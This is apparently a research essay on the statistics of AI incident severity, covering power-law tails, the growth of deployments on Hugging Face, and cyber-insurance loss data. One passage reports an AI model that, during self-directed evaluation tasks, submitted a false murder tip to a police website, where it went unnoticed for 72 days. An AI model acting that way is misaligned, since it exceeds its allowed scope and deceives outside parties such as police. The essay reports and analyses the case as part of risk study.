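By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.26 times its 2023 level, growing roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

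The direction of this result is fairly robust. If any single series is left out, the 2025 ratio is between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. If two are left out, the ratio still falls in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception omits both the incident database and the lawsuits, which leaves only company disclosures with patchy 2023 data. The incident index then rises to 145.8 times its starting level.

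If these growth rates described differences between deployments, γ would be ln 2 / ln 4.5, or about 0.46. With α = 1.17 and b = 1, the severity exponent would fall to 0.71, and the chance that an incident exceeds 100 times the threshold would rise from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 26.

This γ is only an illustration, because it comes from growth over time rather than a comparison across deployments. Suppose every use of AI carries the same risk at any given moment, so that γ is 1, and better models and safeguards cut that risk by 56% a year. Incidents would then double while usage grew 4.5-fold, as in the index.

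The choice of series matters a lot too. The same appendix compares some pairs directly:

| Incident series | Usage series | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries, 2023–2025 | Business spending | about 2.2× | about 25× | 0.24 |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending | about 3× | about 25× | 0.34 |
| OpenAI moderation and reports, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1× | 5.8× | 0.93 |

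The OpenAI comparison is the only one within a single provider, and it implies that incidents rise almost in proportion to use. But OpenAI's figures also rise when the company gets better at catching violations, so they are not conclusive either.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have three annual data points, with several gaps in 2023, and that their incident index mixes actual harms with blocked attempts and unproven allegations. News attention can inflate the database counts, while incidents that have become routine may go unreported. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect, which would mean that true incidents grew faster than the database shows and that the γ implied by its counts is too low. They also acknowledge that the ratio provides no information about the distribution of losses.

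Another difficulty is choosing which footprint to use. The same paper reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. When a provider's model is at fault, the relevant footprint is the provider's. A distribution fitted to thousands of small products would then underestimate the size of the largest failures.

### Harms that grow until someone stops them

A voice-cloning scam can begin with one victim, whether the cloning tool has a thousand users or a hundred million. The size of the harm then depends on how fast it grows and how soon somebody stops it.

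Suppose harm doubles every day and someone stops it at a constant rate of 0.5 per day, so the average incident lasts two days. By the random-stopping result, α is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, 0.5 / ln 2, or about 0.72.

| Days since the start | Share of incidents still growing | Harm, in multiples of the starting harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 2 |
| 2 | 37% | 4 |
| 5 | 8% | 32 |
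| 10 | 1 in 148 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 million |

An average duration of two days sounds reassuring, but because α is below 1, the mean severity is infinite.

*Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) applies this calculation to physical instabilities and traces it to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the geographical distributions of plants and animals. Both rates used here for AI harms are invented. The model also assumes that harm grows exponentially and that the stopping rate never changes, and either assumption could be wrong.

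Exponential growth requires each victim or copy to lead to more, with plenty of potential victims left. It cannot last, because a harm that starts with one person and doubles daily would pass the world's population in 33 days. Some harms never grow exponentially. A fire that spreads outwards at a constant speed burns an area proportional to the square of its duration, so it must burn for ten times as long to become 100 times larger. A harm that doubles daily grows that much in 6.6 days, whatever its current size. If the fire had a constant chance of stopping each day, its final area would have a thinner tail than any Pareto distribution.

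Records of real fires are a useful check because they include durations as well as sizes. Cumming (1999), in *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution*, studied wildfires in Alberta between 1980 and 1998. Their durations appeared exponentially distributed, as a constant stopping rate would predict, and the sizes of fires above 2.5 hectares passed standard tests for a Pareto distribution. But simulations from the fitted distribution would have seriously overpredicted the number of large fires. This may be partly because size was related to duration by a power law, not an exponential. Reed and McKelvey, in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, examined six North American regions and also found that a simple power law did not describe the full range of sizes.

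### Responses that change as harm grows

The assumption of a constant stopping rate is the weakest part of the model. A scam with ten victims may attract no attention, but banks, police and the developer's security team will work to stop one with a million victims.

The model can allow for this. If harm grows at rate g and people stop it at rate λ(x) when its size is x, the survival function on logarithmic axes has slope −λ(x)/g at x. The effective exponent therefore depends on severity, and the tail keeps getting steeper if the response keeps strengthening as harm grows.

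Even a modest rise in the stopping rate makes very large harms much rarer. If the rate starts at 0.5 a day and rises steadily by 0.05 a day, instead of staying at 0.5, the share of incidents that reach 1,024 times their starting harm falls from 1 in 148 to about 1 in 1,800. The share that reach a million times their starting harm falls from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 485 million. This tail bends in the same way as a lognormal's, even though every harm in the model grows exponentially.

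If the stopping rate rises in proportion to the harm itself, the harm follows a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, x^(−α) e^(−βx). Statisticians call this tempering. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, give a similar reason for tempering in insurance, where companies may inspect the most expensive claims more closely. The tail is then thinner than the mid-sized claims would suggest. A hard limit, such as the maximum payout on a policy, cuts off the tail more abruptly. In their data on annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, the 15 largest values depart from the straight line.

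The Pareto tail can survive a strengthening response. If the response reaches full strength and stays there, the tail becomes straight again at a higher exponent. At a maximum of 1 a day, for instance, α would be 1.44. *On the Emergence of a Power Law* (2020), which applies the random-age argument to COVID-19 case counts, shows that it is enough for the longest durations to become rarer at an exponential rate, even if the shorter ones don't.

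The response could also weaken as harm grows. Switching off one account may be enough to end a small incident, but a large one may involve copies that nobody controls. The stopping rate would then fall, and the largest incidents would be more common than we would expect from the small ones.

It will be hard to tell which of these happens, even with good records. Tremblay, Duchesne and Cumming (2018), in *Survival analysis and classification methods for forest fire size*, found no statistically significant effect from the method of initial attack on a fire. They also found hints of reverse causality, which could arise if agencies choose resources based on how much they expect a fire to grow. AI incident records could have the same problem. If the most dangerous incidents get the strongest responses, intervention may look useless in a simple comparison.

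Some companies keep the necessary timings, at least for technical faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), a study of Microsoft's services, found that time to mitigation differed significantly between incidents in language-model services and other cloud services. Infrastructure problems caused most of the language-model incidents, so we can probably learn little from these durations about scams or dangerous advice.

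### When nobody notices

People can respond to an incident only after they notice it, which can take a long time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

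With a constant stopping rate of 0.5 a day, the chance that an incident lasts 72 days is less than one in a quadrillion. But this harm was not growing, because the website's filter had marked the tip as spam before any person knew about the incident, and the site never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The case shows that detection can be slow, but it provides no evidence that the delay made the harm worse, and failures with little visible effect are also the most likely to go unnoticed.

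Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another long delay. The company identified an incident from January 2026 only after finding more transcripts in August, which an earlier search had missed. In both cases the developer was searching its own logs, and companies that do not search may take longer or never find out.

The effect of such delays on the tail depends on whether they vary. If every incident goes unnoticed for exactly three days while harm doubles daily, every severity becomes eight times larger and α stays the same. Suppose instead that people stop nine incidents in ten at a rate of 0.5 a day, but stop the tenth at only 0.1 a day because it is hard to notice. The chance that an incident lasts ten days rises from 1 in 148 to 1 in 23. Far enough into the tail, nearly all incidents are of the hard-to-notice kind, and α falls to 0.14.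 An average response time can therefore be very misleading if some harms grow quickly and stay hidden.

### Harms confined to one service

Exposure and growth can also limit each other. A manipulative chatbot might affect more and more people, but only among its users. The severity is then the smaller of the service's number of users and the size the harm would have reached with unlimited potential victims.

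Severity exceeds x only if footprint and growth both exceed x. If the two are independent, their probabilities of exceeding x multiply, so their tail exponents add. A footprint exponent of 1.17 and a growth exponent of 0.72 give a severity exponent of 1.89, a thinner tail than either would produce alone. If larger services also have more incidents, with an illustrative γ of 0.46, the footprint exponent falls to 0.71 and the severity exponent falls to 1.43.

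This limit does not apply to a harm that can spread beyond the service where it began, for example between AI agents from different companies, so its exponent returns to 0.72. If the incident rate does not depend on size and both tails start at the same threshold, the chance of exceeding 100 times that threshold rises from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 28. Most plausible errors in the footprint exponent would change this chance much less.

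## Whether AI deployments grow in proportion to their size

The base case's footprint exponent of 1.17 depends on invented growth rates and on the assumption that those rates are the same for a service with 10,000 users as for one with 10 million. Economists have tested that assumption on firms for decades. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on AI deployments, although the data to do so now exist.

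### What a test involves

In *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*, Fujiwara, Di Guilmi and colleagues split Gibrat's model into three assumptions: a unit's growth does not depend on its size, growth in one period does not predict growth in the next, and units do not affect one another. The first is Gibrat's law, under which neither the average nor the volatility of growth depends on size.

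The usual test of average growth is a regression:

ln S_next − ln S = a + b ln S + error

Gibrat's law requires b = 0, and a negative b means that smaller units grow faster. To test volatility, researchers check whether the spread of the errors changes with size. To test independence over time, they regress this year's growth on last year's.

Even a small negative b can make very large sizes much rarer than they would be under a Pareto tail. Suppose b is −0.05 a year and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sizes then settle into a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 1.6, in log size. About 1 unit in 500 exceeds 100 times the median, fairly close to the 1 in 220 that exceed 100 times the threshold under a Pareto tail with α = 1.17. At 10,000 times, the chances are about 1 in 230 million for the lognormal and 1 in 48,000 for the Pareto tail.

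Measurement error can produce a b of the same size. If a service's user count happens to be too high this year, the service will probably appear to shrink next year. If the logarithms of true sizes have a standard deviation of 2 and the measurement errors have one of 0.5, b comes out at −0.25/4.25, or about −0.06, even when true growth follows Gibrat's law. Closures cause a similar bias. Small services that shrink often shut down, so those that remain in the data are mostly ones that grew.

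In the other common method, researchers sort units into size classes, plot the distribution of growth rates in each class, and check whether the curves coincide. This tests at once whether the mean, volatility and shape of the distribution vary with size, but it needs many units in every class.

### The record for firms

John Sutton's 1997 review *Gibrat's Legacy* is the standard guide to tests of Gibrat's law on firms. Ishikawa, Fujimoto and Mizuno recommend it in *Shape of Growth Rate Distribution Determines the Type of Non-Gibrat's Property* (2018). Individual studies disagree, but according to Fujiwara and colleagues, economists generally think that among small and medium-sized firms that survive, smaller ones grow faster.

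Stanley and colleagues found in 1996 that larger firms also have less volatile growth, with the standard deviation of growth rates falling as size^(−β), where β is below ½. If a firm were made up of many equal, independent parts, β would be exactly ½, as in Simon's model, and a firm 10,000 times larger would be 100 times less volatile. With a β of 0.2, chosen for illustration, it would be only about six times less volatile. So the parts of a large firm must move together to some extent, and the users of a large AI service probably do too.

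Among large firms the law does much better. Fujiwara and colleagues examined British and French firms above cutoffs such as 150 employees or €30 million in assets. They divided the firms into five size classes spanning a hundredfold range, and the growth distributions nearly coincided, whether they measured size by assets, sales or employees. The firms' sizes also had Pareto tails, with α between 0.89 and 1.00. (The data exclude firms that failed or shrank below the cutoff, so this is a result about survivors.)

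Ishikawa and colleagues had records of about 800,000 Japanese firms, which let them study smaller firms as well. Among firms with profits above 100 million yen, the distribution of profit growth barely changed with size. Between 1 million and 16 million yen, firms with larger profits were less likely to see them grow and more likely to see them shrink. The size distribution also differed between the two ranges, with a Pareto tail at the top and a lognormal in the middle. In *Non-Gibrat's law in the middle scale region*, Tomoyose, Fujimoto and Ishikawa (2008) reproduced this combination with a simulation in which Gibrat's law held only above a cutoff.

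Gibrat's law could therefore produce a Pareto tail in the sizes of AI deployments even if it holds only among the largest ones.

A Pareto tail in AI footprints would not establish that AI deployments follow Gibrat's law. Fujiwara and colleagues prove that a Pareto tail and Gibrat's law imply each other under a condition called detailed balance, which requires moves between any two sizes to be equally common in both directions. The firms they studied met this condition. AI services in a boom do not, because many more of them grow from 1 million users to 10 million than shrink back.

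### How unequal are AI footprints?

The best public data come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiles weekly data on 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads.

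Neither study fits a tail exponent. Very different distributions could produce the 80% figure, which Bhandari and colleagues compare to the "80-20 rule" often associated with Pareto. One is a power law in which the nth most popular model has n^(−1/α) times the downloads of the most popular, with an α of about 0.8. Another is a lognormal whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation between 4 and 5.

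The Pareto version also implies that the most popular model has more than a fifth of all downloads. In the all-time ranking that Longpre and colleagues compiled, the top model has 2.9%. The comparison is loose because they count at most one download per user per day, and this ranking includes only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest the tail thins out near the top.

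Revenue gives a different rough estimate of α. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and 50 with more than $100 million. If the tail is Pareto, a fivefold drop in number for a tenfold rise in size means α = log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70. That would be too heavy a tail for Simon's mechanism, which cannot produce an α below 1. But the count may have missed more of the smaller products, which are easier to overlook. If 100 products really had more than $100 million in revenue, α would be 1.

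Other measures are harder to use. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks models by use. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited, and its figures are skewed towards models that developers cannot access directly elsewhere. Chatbot user counts are hard to compare because ChatGPT's are weekly and Gemini's are monthly.

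Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because software still downloads some old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests.

### Growth measured against size

No published study appears to have regressed the growth of AI deployments on their size, or to have compared growth across size classes. The closest is the one by Bhandari and colleagues, who tracked how many fine-tuned versions each base model accumulated, meaning copies that other developers had trained further. They borrowed a growth curve from research on scientific citations. If c is the number of fine-tuned versions, it can be written as

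ln(1 + c) = λ F(t)

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages, and λ is the model's "relative fitness", which sets its final size.

Growth along this curve is proportional, in that the percentage growth of 1 + c at a given age depends on λ and on the timing of F, but not separately on how many fine-tuned versions already exist. However, each model keeps the same λ for life. If two models have the same timing, one with λ = 8 always grows 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale as one with λ = 5, and it ends up with 2,980 fine-tuned versions instead of 147. Among models of the same age, the larger ones therefore tend to keep growing faster, which shows up in a simple regression as a violation of Gibrat's law. Persistent differences in growth rates can also make the tail of a size distribution much heavier than average growth would suggest, as Beare and Toda found for Japanese municipalities.

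The curve fitted most models reasonably well, but a minority had abrupt jumps that pushed the estimates of λ to meaningless values as high as 10⁷. Extrapolating from the curve is also risky. From 20 days of downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Bhandari and colleagues projected 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues found that R1 had 2.8% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, or at most about 62 million. Their count leaves out repeat downloads, which may explain part of the gap, but the projection was probably far too high.

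Some evidence suggests that growth slows. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and grouped them into families, each made up of a base model and its descendants. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their percentage growth fell as they got larger.

These families were getting older as well as larger, so their slowing growth may not be the clear violation of Gibrat's law that it appears to be. A young family that is already large will keep growing fast if age causes the slowdown, but not if size does. Ten curves, chosen because the families ended up large, are not enough to tell which is the cause.

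*Learning From the Best* (2026) uses 31 features of the documentation, repositories, platform settings and technical design of 66,909 Hugging Face models to predict which ones are popular. This can help explain why some models are popular, but it does not measure how a model's current popularity affects its later growth.

A proper test looks feasible because Longpre and colleagues released their weekly download histories. A researcher could sort models into tenfold size classes, compare their growth over the following three months, and repeat the comparison among models of the same age. The test would need to account for two of the data's filters, which keep only models that were still public at the time of collection and had at least 200 downloads in total. Both filters remove small models that failed, so the remaining small ones would seem to grow unusually fast.

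The number of models is less of a problem. If the logarithms of sizes have a standard deviation of 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 0.5, then with a hundred independent models, a b of −0.05 would be two standard errors from zero. Gibrat's law matters most for the tail among the very largest models, but their sizes vary less and their independence is doubtful. The test would therefore need more models from this group, which has the fewest.

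### Three providers, 88% of spending

Trout and colleagues took their figure for the top three model providers, over 80% of deployments, from the report by Tully and colleagues, who work at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It gives these shares of the market for language models that businesses use through an API, an interface that connects their own software to a provider's model:

| Provider | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 | Change |
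|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 0.54× |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 3.3× |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 3.0× |
| Total | 69% | 88% | 1.3× |

The 88% is an estimated share of spending, not of deployments. A thousand small companies running cheap models could together spend less than one bank. The estimate comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers. Tully and colleagues weighted the survey by the scale of each company's use and checked it against public financial reports. The estimate leaves out consumer chatbots and companies outside the US. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first.

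The market is concentrated, but the degree of concentration changes quickly. Months earlier, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also shows concentration, though its measure excludes established companies such as Google.

(The same Menlo report is the source for a statement in Trout and colleagues that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Spending rose from $11.5 billion to $37 billion, which is a 3.2-fold increase, or growth of about 220%.)

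The table exaggerates how fast small providers grow because it includes only the companies that led in 2025. A provider that had 7% in 2023 and then collapsed would not appear. This limits the table's use as a test of Gibrat's law. The largest of the three providers lost share and the two smaller ones tripled theirs. A regression on the three gives a b of about −0.95 over two years, which would mean that a provider's size in 2023 had almost no bearing on its size in 2025.

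### Launches and retirements

When a company makes a new model the default in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the model goes from almost no users to hundreds of millions within days. This jump is not the product of many small random growth factors. The old model may lose most of its users at the same time, while the chatbot stays the same size. Gibrat's law could therefore hold for services but not for models.

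Which measure of deployment size matters for severity depends on whether the fault lies in the service or in the model. An open model's download count may greatly understate its footprint, because a fault in the model could pass into repackaged copies whose downloads are counted separately. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

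A launch can also be large by one measure and small by another. DeepSeek's R1 was the most downloaded of the models created in the year to August 2025, but Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put DeepSeek at 1% of business usage in July 2025.

The random-age model assumes that AI models are retired at a constant rate, regardless of their age or size. Actual retirements break this assumption because a company that runs its own models can retire an old one even if it still has many users. If every model were retired by the age of four, the Pareto tail would be as short as in an industry that is only four years old. Downloaded models are different, since the copies keep working after the developer withdraws the original.

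Governments can also shrink a model's footprint by restricting who may use it. Trout and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from June 2026 that the US had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Such a restriction depends on what a model can do, so it is not the kind of random shock Gibrat had in mind.

### Ceilings and shared shocks

A service with 1 million users can double about 13 times before it reaches the world's population, but one with 1 billion can double only three times. User growth must therefore eventually slow among the largest services, where Gibrat's law has to hold to produce a Pareto tail. Spending is less limited, because existing customers can spend more. Business spending on generative AI rose about 22-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to Tully and colleagues, and some of that increase could have come from existing customers.

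Deployments also do not appear to grow independently of one another. After Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was released in 2022, models of its type rose from less than 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% within about a year, and thousands of community members built on it. Longpre and colleagues found that over the following period, the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model developers, accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

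A shock that multiplies the size of every deployment by the same factor changes the scale of the distribution but not α, though it makes growth harder to measure. If the growth shocks of 1,000 products have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the products provide as much information about average growth as ten independent products would.

Shocks that affect only one provider's customers violate the assumption more seriously, because they make whole groups of products grow at different rates. With three providers dominating business use, a data set of thousands of products might contain only a few independent growth histories. Size could also affect exposure to these shocks. The developer of a large product can afford to support several providers and switch when one raises prices or breaks something, while the developer of a small product may have to wait for a fix. Growth would then be less volatile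 for large products than for small ones, as it is for firms.

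## Fitting the tail, with cyber losses as the test case

Cyber insurers have long had to deal with many customers depending on a few providers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at many organisations on the same day. Cyber losses also resemble AI incidents in that attackers adapt to defences, every copy of a program has the same flaws, and a single failure can affect one person or a hundred million.

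Cyber losses also have better records. By 2015 nearly every US state required organisations to report breaches of sensitive customer data, and insurers keep a file on every claim. Researchers have therefore fitted tails to hundreds of cyber losses measured on a single scale, but they still disagree about the tail's shape.

### From a list of losses to an exponent

Estimating α from the slope of a straight line fitted to a histogram of the losses on logarithmic axes can give a value that is far too low. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested this method on 10,000 artificial values from a distribution with a known α of 1.5. The slope gave an α of 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened with size. An α of 0.39 would mean that 1 event in 6 exceeds 100 times the threshold, when the true share is 1 in 1,000.

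Their own method relies on a simple property of Pareto tails. If x₀ is the tail threshold, the natural logarithm of x/x₀ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. So α is one divided by the average of these logarithms:

α = k / [ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₀) + … + ln(x_k/x₀)]

where k is the number of events above the threshold. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the α that makes the observed data most probable. Specialists in extreme values call it the Hill estimator.

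Suppose five cyberattacks cost $2 million, $3 million, $5 million, $9 million and $40 million, and the threshold is $1 million. The logarithms add up to 9.29, so α is 5/9.29, or 0.54.

The standard error is about α/√k, which here is 0.24. Five events are too few, but the error shrinks slowly as the number grows. With 50 events in the tail and an estimated α of 1.2, the standard error is still 0.17. Within two standard errors of that estimate, the chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold ranges from 1 in 53 to 1 in 1,200.

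All this assumes we know where the tail starts. A threshold that is too low includes events from the curved part of the distribution, and one that is too high leaves few events to fit. Clauset and colleagues try each observed value as the threshold, fit α above it, and measure the largest gap (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) between the fitted distribution and the data. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. The formula α/√k leaves out the uncertainty in this choice, so it understates the uncertainty in α.

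The estimator returns a number even if the data have no Pareto tail, so the next step is to test the fit. Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial data sets from the fitted distribution and fit each one from scratch. The p-value is the share of these data sets whose gap is larger than the gap in the real data. Refitting matters because a curve fitted to some data lies closer to them than the true curve does. They reject the Pareto tail if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value is only weak evidence for a Pareto tail, since a test on a small data set rarely rules anything out.

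The last step is to compare the Pareto tail with alternatives such as a lognormal. Each event in the tail contributes the logarithm of its probability density under the Pareto fit minus the logarithm of its density under the lognormal fit. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio R, which is positive if the Pareto fit is better. A second p-value shows whether R is further from zero than chance would explain.

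Insurance data often need another correction. Albrecher and Beirlant explain that an insurer may know only a lower bound for a large loss, because the policy stops paying at a limit or because the claim is still open. If the policies in the example paid at most $10 million, the $40 million loss would appear as $10 million, and the estimate of α would rise to 0.63, making the tail look too thin. The standard correction counts only the four complete losses in the numerator and keeps all five logarithms in the denominator. This gives 0.51, much closer to the original 0.54.

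### Why a lognormal is hard to rule out

On logarithmic axes, the density of a lognormal gets steeper by ln(r)/σ² when size rises by a factor of r, where σ is the standard deviation of log size. If σ is 3, the slope changes by 4.6/9, or about 0.5, over two factors of ten. (This is the actual slope. The "apparent exponent" that Malevergne and colleagues use for a spreading lognormal changes half as fast.)

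A change of 0.5 in the exponent greatly affects forecasts but is hard to detect in a small sample. If a tail has 100 events and α is around 0.7, only about four events exceed 100 times the threshold. An exponent estimated from four events has a standard error of half its value.

The choice of test can also affect which distribution appears to fit. The economists Eeckhout and Levy both studied US city populations from the 2000 census. Eeckhout tested the whole distribution and found a lognormal, while Levy focused on the largest 0.6% of cities and found a Pareto tail. Malevergne and colleagues attributed the disagreement to tests with too little power, and noted that Eeckhout's test depends mostly on the centre of the distribution.

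Their sharper test compares only the Pareto and the lognormal. For values x above the threshold x₀, the logarithm of x/x₀ follows an exponential distribution if the tail is Pareto, and the upper part of a normal curve if it is lognormal. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, while the upper part of a normal curve has a smaller one. The test divides the standard deviation of these logarithms by their mean and checks whether the result is significantly below 1. No other unbiased test of a Pareto tail against a lognormal is more likely to detect the lognormal.

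Malevergne and colleagues applied this test to the census data and found support for a Pareto tail, with an α of 1.4 ± 0.1, among roughly the 1,000 largest cities, which held more than half of the population. When they lowered the threshold to include smaller cities, the lognormal became the better model. The Hill estimates were also stable for thresholds within the top 1,000 cities and drifted at lower thresholds, whereas in artificial lognormal data they did not stabilize at any threshold.

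Even this test needs a lot of events. For a lognormal, the ratio depends only on how far out the threshold lies. It is 0.85 if the tail contains the top 16% of events and 0.91 if it contains the top 2.3%. Under a Pareto tail, the ratio varies by chance by about 1/√k, where k is the number of tail events. Detecting the lognormal four times out of five would therefore take about 240 tail events at the first threshold and about 600 at the second, which would require some 26,000 losses in total.

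### The dispute over data breaches

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the US, from 2000 to November 2008. Above 70,000 stolen identities, they found a Pareto tail with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1, spanning more than a thousandfold range of sizes. The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. They did not test a lognormal. The only alternative they tested was a stretched exponential, which also bends downwards on logarithmic axes.

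Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, instead modelled breaches of every size. They fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 with known numbers of records, and rejected all but the lognormal. But testing the whole distribution has the same weakness here as it did for cities, and the lognormal visibly departed from the data above a million records.

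Edwards and colleagues argue that the earlier Pareto tail is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. Their published parameters support this over the range Maillart and Sornette could observe. For malicious breaches, the median is 3,141 records and the standard deviation of log size is about 3.3. The Hill estimator, applied above 70,000 records to a very large sample from that lognormal, would give a tail exponent of 0.57, not far from 0.7 ± 0.1. The table compares the two curves for a breach that has already exceeded 70,000 records.

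| Records exceeded | Pareto tail, α = 0.7 | Lognormal for malicious breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 7 million | 1 in 25 | 1 in 18 |
| 70 million | 1 in 126 | about 1 in 150 |
| 700 million | 1 in 631 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 billion | about 1 in 3,200 | about 1 in 41,000 |

The curves are close up to 70 million records, and few breaches in either data set were larger than that. At 700 million records, the curves differ by a factor of three.

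In December 2016 Yahoo disclosed a breach in this range, in which attackers had stolen data from more than a billion accounts. The lognormal implies about a 1% chance that a malicious US breach of a billion records would become public in the three years from September 2015. A Pareto tail with α = 0.7, combined with about 50 US breaches a year above 50,000 records, implies about 13%. The Yahoo breach therefore favours the heavier tail, but it cannot settle which tail is right because it is a single event chosen for its size.

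Researchers also disagree about whether breaches were getting worse. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) merged two databases and studied 619 breaches worldwide, each of more than 50,000 records, from January 2007 to April 2015. These accounted for fewer than 10% of all the breaches but over 99% of the stolen records. A Pareto tail with a maximum size fit best, and its α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. By then, a breach that passed 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million.

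Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum breach size at about 200 million records and expected it to rise by half within five years. Yahoo's breach was several times larger than that. They had warned that the limit might not hold, and mentioned Facebook, which then had 1.4 billion users. A limit estimated from past losses can be far too low if there are much larger targets that nobody has breached yet.

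Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either the size or the number of US breaches. A security company's report implied a 282% rise in the total number of stolen records for 2013. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a model with no trend, the total rose by at least that much in 17.6% of year-to-year changes. With tails this heavy, a few huge breaches can sharply raise a year's total by chance.

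The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wheatley and colleagues included other countries, where large breaches were becoming more frequent. The main model in *Hype and heavy tails* allows the typical breach to grow or shrink over time but keeps the spread of log sizes fixed, so it could miss a change confined to the tail. However, Edwards and colleagues tested breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and found no trend in those either. Missing data could also affect both results. Wheatley and colleagues had to leave out breaches of unknown size, which made up nearly 40% of their events.

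### Does the size of an organisation explain the tail?

Breach data also allow a rough check of the exposure model, in which the severity exponent is (α − γ)/b. α describes the sizes of organisations, γ is how fast the frequency of incidents rises with size, and b is how fast the harm per incident rises with size. For US-listed companies, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the frequency of breaches rose as market value to the power of 0.6 (γ), and the size of the largest breaches, measured at the 90th percentile, as market value to the power of 0.66 (b).

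Large firms often have a size exponent close to 1. With an exponent of 1, the formula gives (1 − 0.6)/0.66, or about 0.61. Wheatley and colleagues got 0.47 when they fitted a single exponent to the whole period.

Maillart and Sornette had earlier made a similar argument, finding that the largest breaches grew as an organization's number of employees to the power of 1.3. If breaches are equally frequent in organizations of every size, the severity exponent should be 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which agrees with their measured 0.7 ± 0.1.

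The agreement is encouraging, but the two calculations use quite different values of γ and b. Both also estimate b from the worst breaches among organisations of each size rather than typical ones, and in the data on listed companies the effect of company size levelled off above $10 billion. In a preliminary check, Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the enrolment of US universities and the size of their breaches.

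### Insurance claims from events with many victims

A flaw in a widely used AI model is more like an event that harms many organisations at once than like a typical data breach, which happens at one. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied such events in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They call those that cost at least $1 billion "cyber cats", short for catastrophes, and smaller ones "cyber kittens".

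There are too few cyber catastrophes to fit a distribution to them alone. The best list, by Tom Johansmeyer, has 24 in 30 years and six in the last decade. Henderson and colleagues therefore assumed that large and small events come from one distribution, and looked for the small ones in cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a Google language model to read the description of each claim, decide whether it belonged to a wider event, and name the event. They dropped events with only one victim, which left over 150 events from more than 5,000 claims. They then checked 300 of the claims assigned to events and 300 that the model had labelled as isolated, and found four errors in the first group and none in the second.

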